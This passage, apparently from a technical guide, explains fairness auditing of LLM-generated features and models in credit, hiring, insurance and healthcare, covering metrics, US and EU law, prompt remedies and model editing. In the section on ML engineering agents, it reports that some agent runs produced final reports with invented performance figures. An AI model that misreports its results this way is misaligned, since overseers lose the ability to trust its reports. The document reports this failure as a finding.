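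Insurers mostly decide what price to charge rather than whether to offer cover. The likely harm is that a group pays too much for its risk, so calibration is a better fit than equal opportunity. If drivers in both groups pay £600 on average, but claims average £480 in A and £420 in B, then B pays £1.43 per pound of claims and A pays £1.25. An insurer could close this gap using a feature that only marks group membership, by basing each person's price on their group's average claims. So the insurer should also check that each feature predicts claims among people of the same group. The employer rating in the lending example failed a similar check.

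In hiring, the recorded outcome is often the weakest part of the data. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, this definition disadvantages them even if they do the job better. He also describes a British medical school that in the 1980s trained an admissions program on its own past decisions, which had discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. A program that copied those decisions perfectly would have had a true-positive rate of 1 in every group, and so would have satisfied equal opportunity. An employer with such records should start with selection rates, and use equal opportunity only if it has a credible measure of job performance.

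The usual harm in healthcare is missing someone who needs help, which again suggests equal opportunity, together with calibration against a direct measure of illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a score that used patients' predicted costs to decide who should get extra care. The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so checking it only against costs would not have revealed a problem. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, because the health system had spent less on them. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

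### Small groups, intersections and missing data

The lender's 20-point gap in true-positive rates is estimated from 400 repayers in A and 350 in B, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 26 points. With a tenth as many applicants, the interval would run from 2 to 38 points. An auditor should report such intervals, because in a small sample a serious gap can fail to appear, or a gap can appear by chance where none exists.

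Looking at one attribute at a time can hide problems at their intersection. A feature could return "yes" for 50% of men and 90% of women in group A, and for 90% of men and 50% of women in group B. With equal numbers in each cell, men, women, group A and group B would all have a rate of 70%. But checking every combination leaves little data for each one. Two groups, two sexes and five age bands give 20 cells with an average of 50 applicants each. If each cell had 35 repayers and the feature returned "yes" for 70% of them everywhere, chance alone would put the best and worst cells nearly 30 points apart on average. It is better to choose a few combinations in advance, pool several years of data, and treat a large gap in a tiny cell as a reason to collect more data.

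The protected attribute is often missing from the data. Outside home lending, American lenders generally may not ask applicants about race except to test their own compliance, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose the true approval rates are 80% in group A and 55% in group B, the estimate is right for 80% of the people it assigns to each group, and the errors are unrelated to approval. The lender would then measure rates of 75% and 60%. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 15, and the ratio rises from 0.69 to 0.80, a common pass mark. An auditor who knows the error rate can recover the true gap by dividing 15 by 0.6 (0.8 + 0.8 − 1), which gives 25. This doesn't work if the errors are related to approval, for instance if the method recognises members of B mainly in poor neighbourhoods.

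### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, for example by using sex as an input to a credit model. Its closest technical counterpart is *fairness through unawareness*, the principle that a model should not take protected attributes as inputs. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent.

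The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress later wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. A case usually has three steps. The applicant shows that a practice causes a disparity, the employer shows that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can then point to an alternative that would serve the employer with less disparity.

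Under a test of this kind, "stable occupation" would be vulnerable at the third step. The approval ratio of 0.69 shows a disparity, and the lender could justify the feature because it predicts repayment within both groups. But if home care workers are moved to "yes" on the list, the lender makes more correct decisions and refuses fewer good borrowers in B. A lender that never looked for such a version would have trouble defending the original. None of the three steps requires equalised odds or predictive parity, so a feature can fail both and still be lawful.

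### Hiring: the four-fifths guideline and New York's audits

The best-known threshold comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, so smaller differences can also count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers of people.

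If the lender's approvals were hiring decisions, a ratio of 0.69 would fall well short of the 0.80 pass mark. Correcting the mistake about home care workers would raise the ratio to 0.79, and five more approvals in B would bring it to 0.80. There is no moral difference between 315 and 320 approvals, so a pass mark is a poor target for tuning a feature. The ratio is also insensitive to differences in rejection rates when most people succeed. Selection rates of 98% and 95% give a ratio of 0.97, although the second group's rejection rate is two and a half times the first's.

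The guidelines are now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets them. The Justice Department says the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, selection procedures would be presumed job-related and, as Mondaq reports, liability would be limited to "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". Almost any generated feature that improves prediction on held-out data would pass that test, including one that works mainly as a proxy.

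Former leaders of equal employment agencies dispute the opinion. In a response summarised by Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has applied both kinds of discrimination law for years without finding a conflict. They also criticise the opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion doesn't bind courts and can't repeal Title VII, so disparate-impact liability will outlast the guidelines, as the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes. Experts interviewed in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep analysing their selection rates.

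The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines, so an employer that cites the four-fifths threshold should check which agency oversees it and whether the EEOC has issued its rule.

New York City has enforced its own requirement, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to replace or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates. The auditor calculates *impact ratios*, each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by their combinations. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection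 rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor may leave out a category with less than 2% of the data.

An audit of this kind covers the tool's final output. A biased generated feature could go unnoticed if another feature offset it, and the bias would show up in the output if the employer later removed the offsetting feature.

### Credit: what the 2026 federal rule changed

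The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because someone receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that removed this test. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

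The CFPB's main argument rests on the wording of the law. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as employment law's "otherwise adversely affect". The credit act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic, which the CFPB reads as referring to motive. Opponents replied that Congress passed the act soon after *Griggs* and that committee reports of the time support the effects test. The CFPB accepts that the reports support this view but gives the wording more weight.

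The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear liability for unequal results will start to consider race or sex when they design their policies, and will avoid innovative methods whose effects on groups are uncertain. Critics pointed out that the proposal gave no examples of lenders considering race or sex for this reason. They also argued that complex AI systems make an effects test more important. That seems right for generated features, because a language model can sort job titles by a stereotype without anyone at the lender intending or noticing it.

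A neutral-looking feature now violates the regulation only if it works as a proxy that someone designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected characteristic. "Stable occupation" would pass this test as long as the lender didn't choose it for that purpose. The answer is less clear if the language model's comment links a feature to sex, as GPT-4's comment on names ending in "a" did. A lender that read such a comment and kept the feature would probably find it harder to deny intent.

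Several older restrictions remain. A statistically sound credit scoring system may use age if it doesn't count an older applicant's age against them, but it may not use any other characteristic protected by the act. This would rule out the column in the German credit dataset that combines marital status with sex, any feature that a language model builds directly from that column, and some of the age bands that a system like CAAFE might propose. Lenders must also revalidate such scoring systems regularly, using their own data.

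They also have to give refused applicants specific reasons, which can be difficult with a generated feature. The regulation's sample form lists "temporary or irregular employment" as a reason. That would be false for a home care worker with a permanent contract, even though it reasonably describes what the feature supposedly measures.

Disparate impact also remains part of lending law. The Supreme Court accepted it under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, but has never decided whether it applies under the credit act. Greenberg Traurig notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*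 (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

States can set their own rules, and lenders are fighting some of those too. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender that operates in several states would be unwise to stop measuring its approval ratios. But it should get legal advice before it selects features by their effect on a protected group, because a court might see that as disparate treatment.

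### Insurance rules in the American states

Individual states regulate most insurance in the United States, and some have rules that apply directly to generated features. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits unfair discrimination through external consumer data, which includes occupation, education and purchasing habits, and through models that use such data. The law's regulation first applied to life insurers, and since October 2025 it has also covered health insurers and insurers of private cars. These insurers must have a documented system for governing such data and models, and must report on it to the state.

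New York's financial regulator issued more detailed guidance in July 2024. An insurer should first test whether its use of external data or AI has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should establish a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then search for a less discriminatory alternative. Possible measures include the ratio of favourable outcomes between groups and tests of whether a difference could be due to chance. An insurer using a language model's "driver risk" score would need to do this analysis, and showing that the score improves predictions would be only part of it.

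Many other states have adopted a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners published in 2023. It says insurers should have a written programme for managing AI systems, including those they buy from vendors, and should produce their records when a regulator asks. It doesn't prescribe a fairness measure.

### The EU's high-risk duties

European discrimination law has a counterpart to disparate impact called *indirect discrimination*. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that such laws don't apply if a system invents categories unrelated to protected characteristics. For example, a generated feature could penalise everyone who works for an obscure employer, and discrimination law might not help them.

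The EU's AI Act adds duties for *high-risk* systems, including those used for hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding eligibility for public healthcare. Motor insurance pricing isn't on the list. AI in many medical devices falls into a separate high-risk category for regulated products.

The main duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Systems in use before those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. It isn't obvious whether replacing the language model that generates a feature would count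 as a significant change.

Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, will have to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to correct them. They will also need risk management, human oversight, logs and technical documentation. Deployers will have to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it for credit or for life and health insurance. The act sets no numerical threshold for fairness, and Ceccon and colleagues complain that it does not specify how providers should detect and correct bias.

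The act exempts some preparatory tasks, and a vendor might claim this exemption by arguing that its language model only prepares data for someone else's decision. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. A model that rates each applicant's reliability would almost certainly count as profiling, whereas a tool that only converts scanned letters into text might not. The amended act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its duties. A lender that develops its own credit model and rents a language model to build features should negotiate the agreement early.

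The amendment makes it easier to use sensitive personal data in an audit. Data protection law strictly limits the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, but Article 4a now allows providers and deployers to process these data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, for both high-risk and other systems. They have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and record why. They may not pass the data to other parties, and have to delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

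Sex and age are not special categories, so a basic audit by sex or age doesn't depend on this exception. For an audit by ethnicity, the ban on sharing the data probably means the lender can't send applicants' ethnicity to an outside company's language model, even to check that model's own features. The lender would have to join the features to the ethnicity data on its own computers.

### Records of how a feature came about

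The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates insurance supervision in the EU, has guidance for many systems outside the high-risk category, including motor insurance systems. Its *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) sets out what national supervisors should expect from insurers, in proportion to the risks. The records it describes cover how an insurer built each engineered feature and the feature's intended purpose.

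For "stable occupation", a useful record would contain the exact version of the language model, the full prompt, and the answer for every job title. The answers matter more than the prompt because nobody can reproduce them if a hosted model changes or disappears. The lender should also keep the validation results, the measures for each group, and the alternatives it tried, including the list with home care workers moved to "yes". The lender itself has to state its intention, because a "Usefulness" comment from the language model gives a plausible reason for the feature but doesn't explain why the lender decided to use it.

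## Instructing the model to produce fair features

A lender can prevent some bias before the language model generates any features. The lender can remove protected columns from the data it gives the model, tell the model in the prompt not to use them, ask for fairness in general terms, or choose a model with weaker stereotypes. In experiments, banning columns by name worked much better than asking for fairness. Removing the columns is even more reliable, but other columns can still reveal the protected attribute.

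### What models do without an instruction

CAAFE's standard prompt doesn't mention protected attributes, so it matters what language models do by default. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) measured this for generated pipeline code. Ten language models wrote programs for seven prediction tasks, including creditworthiness, employee performance and insurance charges. Each task had 50 differently worded prompts, which listed up to 11 ordinary columns, two or three protected ones such as race, sex and age, and three deliberately useless ones: an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number. The models could use any of these columns. In one version they had to write an if-then program, and in the other they had to train a predictive model, such as a random forest.

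On average, 88.3% of the pipelines and 58.7% of the if-then programs used a protected column as an input. (The paper's abstract gives 87.7% and 59.2%.) The pipeline figures ranged from 71.2% for Gemma 3 27B to 98.6% for CodeGemma 7B. The figure for GPT-5 Mini, the only commercial model in the study, was 79.3%.

The models did leave out other columns. Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1% of the protected columns but only 11.0% of the useless ones. Bui and colleagues interpret this as a "deliberate choice", but a simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to use only useful attributes and, unlike favourite colour, age and sex can help predict income. The models seem to have selected columns by whether they improve prediction, which is also the standard that CAAFE's acceptance rule applies.

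When the number of ordinary columns in the crime dataset was raised from 5 to 90, Llama's use of protected columns fell from 90% to 20% in if-then programs, but only from 95% to 93% in pipelines. The drop was presumably larger in if-then programs because they have room for only a few conditions. Lenders often have wide tables, so the pipeline result is more relevant to them.

These percentages measure a risk rather than an actual disparity, because Bui and colleagues didn't run the programs to see how differently they would treat men and women. An if-then rule that refuses women harms them, but a trained model with sex as an input may give it almost no weight. So although pipelines include protected columns more often, they don't necessarily discriminate more. The study also counted more columns as protected than most laws do, including an employee's city and an insurance customer's region.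 It didn't examine proxies.

The researchers checked 180 pipelines by hand and found that all of them used the protected columns as ordinary inputs. None used them for a good reason, such as measuring or correcting bias.

Nine of the ten models were open, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and all ten are now old. Larger models weren't reliably better, though. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model used protected columns least, even less than the 72-billion-parameter model.

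### Four prompt remedies and a list of columns

Bui and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt. One told the model to avoid biased code, and another banned the use of sensitive attributes without listing them. The researchers tried each with and without an instruction to think step by step. For four models, they also tested a ban that listed the columns by name: race, sex, age, foreign, foreigners, city and region. The table shows how often, in per cent, a protected column still entered a pipeline:

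| Instruction | CodeGemma 7B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 71.2 | 89.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 |
| Avoid biased code | 97.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 | 74.3 | 90.3 |
| Avoid biased code, step by step | 98.5 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 69.3 | 81.6 |
| No sensitive attributes | 91.3 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 38.1 | 66.5 |
| No sensitive attributes, step by step | 96.8 | 41.3 | 45.6 | 40.4 | 58.1 |
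| None of the listed columns | 76.2 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 | – |

The general request had no effect on average, and Gemma used protected columns more often when given it. Banning sensitive attributes as a category helped, but the models often failed to apply the ban to specific columns in the dataset. In one published example, Llama dropped the favourite colour and the prime number, giving irrelevance as the reason, but kept race and the share of foreigners. Listing the protected columns nearly solved the problem for the three larger models but not for CodeGemma.

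The models could recognise protected columns when asked to. Bui and colleagues collected 280 pipelines and 280 if-then programs, half of which used at least two protected columns. The models classified both types about equally well, with average differences below 1.2 percentage points. The researchers see a contradiction, because the same models used protected columns far more often in pipelines than in if-then programs. But the other half of the programs came from prompts with no protected columns, so a model could pass this test by spotting a word like "race" in the code, which is much easier than leaving out a column that improves prediction.

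The result suggests that a second call to a language model could check each program for protected columns before anyone uses it. If the columns have clear names, ordinary software can do the same by comparing the program's inputs with a list of protected columns.

A lender that can list banned columns in the prompt can also delete them from the table before the language model receives it. Qwen2.5 72B used a banned column in 2.9% of cases, which deleting the columns would have prevented. A ban in the prompt is mainly useful when the model needs a column for another purpose, such as writing code for a fairness test.

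### Naming the attribute in decision rules

Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, also found that naming works, and they ran the programs to test for bias. They had GPT-4o and Gemini write functions that make a yes/no decision from a person's data, such as whether the person is a good credit risk. They then changed only one protected attribute for each person and counted a function as biased if its decision changed for more than 10% of people. From this they calculated the share of biased functions among 100.

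When the prompt required GPT-4o to use every column in the German credit data, 62% of the functions were biased by sex. When the model could leave columns out, the figure was 21%. A prompt for generating features therefore shouldn't require the model to use every column.

A third prompt had GPT-4o list the information it would need for the task before showing it the columns. The share of functions biased by sex on the Adult dataset fell from 78% to 36%, but the share biased by race on Compas rose from 7% to 80%. The fourth prompt explained what a protected attribute is and named the relevant one. The share of biased functions fell to 0% for all nine combinations of dataset and attribute.

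Other remedies worked better for sex than for age. On Adult, step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of functions biased by sex from 78% to 5%, but the share biased by age only fell from 99% to 89%. Chen and colleagues suggest that models recognise sex as a protected attribute more readily than age. Adding worked examples with reasoning reduced the share biased by age to 6%. The reasoning in the published examples for sex states that sex is a protected attribute, so this remedy may also have worked partly by naming the attribute.

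The researchers also tried a team of three agents. One wrote the function, a second judged it using the measured share of changed results, and a third revised it, for up to five rounds. This left 47% of the functions biased by age on Adult, but only 4% on Compas.

The zeros are limited evidence of fairness. A function that ignores the sex column passes this test automatically, even if it uses Adult's "relationship" column, whose values include "husband" and "wife". A function that changes the result for 9% of people also passes.

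### Instructions for scoring people

When a language model scores letters or résumés, the text can reveal race or sex even if those columns have been deleted. The lender can still instruct the model to ignore these attributes. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on hiring decisions. In simple tests, the instructions brought the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

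Instructions to be fair stopped working when the prompt included a real company's name, location and a description of its culture. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models reasoned briefly before answering, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

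An auditor should therefore test the exact prompt the lender will use, including the company description and any quota. An instruction that passed a test in a shorter prompt may fail in the longer one.

Instructions can also shift everyone's score. In a hiring experiment in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), neither a statement encouraging diversity nor a request for reasons consistently reduced gender bias, but the request for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. If a lender trained its downstream model on scores from one prompt and later added a fairness instruction, the same score could mean something different. The lender would then have to score its past applicants again and retrain the downstream model.

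### Asking an agent for a fair pipeline

An agent that builds a whole pipeline has more ways to respond to a request for fairness, because it can also choose the training method and measure the results. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two such agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, to build a classifier that separates malignant from benign skin lesions. The agents received over 17,000 photographs labelled by skin tone, and the researchers tested the classifiers on 656 other photographs, balanced between light and dark skin.

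The task description came in four versions. The first was in the words of a dermatologist and didn't mention fairness. The second added "Be fair towards skin tone." The third specified that the difference in AUC between light and dark skin should be minimal without reducing overall performance. The fourth also suggested methods, such as giving some groups more weight in training. Each agent ran seven times with each version.

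AIDE's pipelines ignored skin tone with the first two versions of the instructions. With the third, three of the seven measured the gap correctly and tried to reduce it, and with the fourth, all seven did. MLZero responded less well. When told to be fair, it used skin tone as an input and gave more weight to the rarer diagnosis, which has nothing to do with skin tone. Even with the most detailed instructions, only two of its seven pipelines reweighted the skin-tone groups.

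None of this made the classifiers fairer. For the darkest skin, the AUC was often close to 0.5, the level of guessing, even in the pipelines that reweighted the groups. Overall, the agents' AUC was at least 10 points below that of a panel of dermatologists. Pipelines written by people trained on versions of the same image collection and were more accurate and fairer, so the images alone can't explain the agents' failure.

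The human-written pipelines used both the overall AUC and the gap between groups to decide which version of the trained model to keep. The agents were told to be fair, but a search of this kind selects pipelines by predictive performance. This difference may matter for generated features, although Richter and colleagues didn't test whether it caused the failure. CAAFE has the same weakness. A fairness instruction can change which features the language model proposes, but the acceptance rule will still keep whichever ones improve prediction.

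The agents' reports were also sometimes false. Because of a bug in AIDE, some runs finished without successfully executing any pipeline, yet their final reports contained invented performance figures. The researchers fixed the bug for their experiment. A lender should still calculate fairness measures itself from the pipeline's actual decisions rather than rely on the agent's report.

This was a small study with one image task, and the results varied widely between runs. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both 2025 models, and today's models write much better code. Newer agents may well achieve real gains from the same instructions, so the study is better evidence of what to check than of what agents can't do. Agents can also have fairness methods built in. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses a correction to suit the user's requirements.

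### Changing the language model itself

A lender can also choose a different language model, but the best choice depends on the prompt, so it makes sense to compare candidates using the final prompt. In the tests by Bui and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B used protected columns least by default, while Qwen2.5 72B used them least when the prompt listed them.

With an open model, the lender can go further and edit the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender. A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers compared the average activations for texts that signalled, say, a Black or a White person, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction, u. During use, they replaced each activation v with

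v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u.

Here u is a direction of length 1, ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the edit, every text lies at the midpoint, so the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish the groups.

The edit kept every gap in interview rates below 2.5 points, including in the realistic prompts where instructions had failed. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group of a historically Black college, such as Howard University. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points depending on the model. The main obstacle is that a lender that rents a model through a commercial interface can't normally edit its activations.

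Another option is to retrain the model. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three small open models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The training lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer and raises that of the other. It also penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities, and any drift from the original model on neutral prompts. The squared-difference penalty is new. Without it, the probability that Gemma 2 gave to the stereotypical answer fell from 81% to 0%, which replaces one bias with the opposite one. With the penalty, it fell to 45%.

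The researchers then used the models to produce inputs for a logistic regression. Each model turned a description of a person into a list of numbers, much as FinBERT did in *LendNova*. These were the demographic parity differences between men and women, before and after the retraining:

| Model | Employment: before | Employment: after | Income: before | Income: after | German credit: before | German credit: after |
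|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.071 | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.079 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.303 | 0.301 | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.303 | 0.302 | 0.038 | 0.024 |

Eight of the nine gaps shrank, and accuracy hardly changed. But no gap shrank by more than 0.017. The large gap in predicted income stayed almost the same, even though the retraining had removed most of the measured stereotype. That isn't surprising, because the logistic regression was still trained on historical incomes. Arzaghi and colleagues report statistically significant improvements, but their tests count how often a gap shrank, not by how much.

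The retraining could also increase bias when the language model made the prediction itself. For Llama on German credit, the demographic parity difference rose from 0.050 to 0.118, and the gap in equalised odds rose from 0.130 to 0.240. German credit is a small dataset, so part of these increases may be noise.

Since the descriptions included each person's sex, the experiment doesn't show how much retraining would help a lender that had already removed that information. For such a lender, the stereotypes that matter are those about jobs and neighbourhoods. The training questions compared men with women, so retraining may not have changed how the models judge home care workers.

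### The case for and against unawareness

Removing protected attributes follows the principle of fairness through unawareness, which has advantages. Anyone can check whether a column is among the inputs, and a model without the column can't treat people differently because of its value. In American consumer lending, the law already prohibits using most of these attributes as inputs.

Unawareness can also perform well. In a lending simulation in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), it beat methods that adjust decisions to meet a fairness target. One suggested reason is that such targets can force a lender to approve people who are less likely to repay, or to reject people who would repay. But the data were synthetic, and the protected attributes may have been less closely related to the other columns than in real life, which would favor unawareness.

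Leaving out a column often achieves less in real data because proxies for it remain, such as the names mentioned in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021). In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online platform. They point out that lending algorithms can favour some groups even though lenders exclude race and gender to comply with the law.

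A stronger objection is that unawareness can prevent a model from interpreting other information correctly. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) gives an example in which unawareness leaves both groups and the bank worse off. To illustrate the idea with invented numbers, suppose a lender breaks even when 70% of its borrowers repay. There are two groups of equal size, and half of each group has recently changed jobs. In group A, 90% of the people who changed jobs repay, compared with 40% of those who didn't. In group B, these rates are reversed.

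A model that isn't given the applicant's group estimates a repayment rate of 65% both for people who changed jobs and for people who didn't, so the lender refuses everyone. If the model had the group as an input, the lender could lend profitably to half of each group. Such a complete reversal must be rare, but weaker versions are plausible. In the earlier example of applicants' letters, the language model missed steady incomes more often in group B, and a downstream model could correct for this only if it were given the applicant's group.

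Kelley, Ovchinnikov and Hardoon, in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used data from an online lender to simulate three legal regimes. The lender could collect applicants' gender and use it in the model, collect it without using it as an input, or not collect it. In a summary of the research, *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, Ovchinnikov (2022) writes that collecting protected attributes may reduce discrimination and increase profits.

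This objection applies mainly to the downstream model, which can learn from thousands of past cases how a feature's meaning differs between groups. A language model that writes features from column names and ten sample rows lacks that evidence and would rely mostly on its general associations with women or foreigners. A lender can therefore hide the protected attribute from the language model with little loss of accuracy, even where hiding it from the downstream model would make predictions worse.

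Medicine is an exception. The normal range for haemoglobin differs between men and women, so the prompt must list sex as one of the table's columns for a language model to write a correct "anaemia" feature. A hospital could leave the column in and have a clinician review each feature that uses it.

Auditors need the protected attribute to compare groups. The second of the three regimes allows this comparison because the lender keeps the attribute for checks but gives it to neither model. The main argument against collecting the attribute is privacy. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended that developers use sensitive data to detect bias only where strictly necessary.

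Even with a complete record of people's true attributes, an audit can miss some of the harm, because a language model may guess an attribute wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a loan-servicing agent that infers customers' sex from their names with 85% accuracy. It mislabels 902 of 6,000 accounts, and 314 of those customers face an adverse action, such as a frozen account. If the agent freezes a man's account because it took him for a woman, an audit by true sex counts him among the men and doesn't show that the wrong label led to the freeze.

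The chapter recommends auditing by the inferred attribute as well, recovering it from the agent's written reasoning. This works only if the reasoning mentions the inference. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either. For cases like these, an auditor has to change the name or other clue in an application and see whether the score changes.

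## Testing whether a feature reveals a protected attribute

A generated feature can reveal a protected attribute even if the protected columns were deleted and the prompt was written carefully, so an auditor has to test each feature. The auditor obtains or estimates the protected attribute, then measures how well the feature predicts it and how much the feature adds to what the other columns reveal. Finally, the auditor retrains the downstream model without the feature and compares its accuracy and the gaps between groups with those of the original model.

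American lenders have long reviewed their variables in roughly this way. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about this practice. Lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. Red variables may not enter a model, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear connection to credit. Regulators have set no threshold for any of these tests, and one engineer doubted having ever seen two institutions run them exactly the same way.

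### Obtaining or estimating the attribute

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a popular method for estimating race from surnames and addresses, gives a probability for each group. An auditor can use these probabilities as weights or assign each person to their most likely group. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* that even a yes/no estimate trained to make as few errors as possible can badly distort an audit.

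Suppose the invented lender's applicants live in two neighbourhoods of 500 people. One is 80% group B and the other is 80% group A, and the auditor estimates group from the neighbourhood alone. The error then depends on how the lender makes its decisions:

| How the lender decides | True approval gap | Gap with yes/no estimates | Gap with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| By neighbourhood (55% approved in one, 80% in the other) | 15 points | 25 points | 15 points |
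| By "stable occupation" (80% of A and 55% of B approved in both) | 25 points | 15 points | 9 points |

The estimate based on probabilities is exactly right when the neighbourhood explains the decisions. It is less accurate than the yes/no estimate when the groups differ within each neighbourhood, as they do for a feature based on job titles. The error can go in either direction.

Diana and colleagues show that an estimate can be wrong about many individuals and still give a correct audit. To compare error rates, for example, it needs to satisfy

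E[ẑ · e] / E[ẑ] ≈ E[z · e] / E[z],

where z is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, ẑ is the estimate, e is 1 when the model's decision is wrong, and E is the average over all applicants. The condition has to hold for every model the auditor wants to compare. Training such an estimate requires some people whose group is known, so the lender would have to survey a sample of its applicants.

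### Predicting the group from the feature alone

Several measures describe how closely a feature is related to group membership. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a straight line describes the relationship. R-squared is the share of the variation in group membership that a linear model explains, and with a single feature it equals the correlation squared. Mutual information, measured in bits, also captures nonlinear relationships. The AUC for predicting group is calculated as before, but with membership of group A as the outcome.

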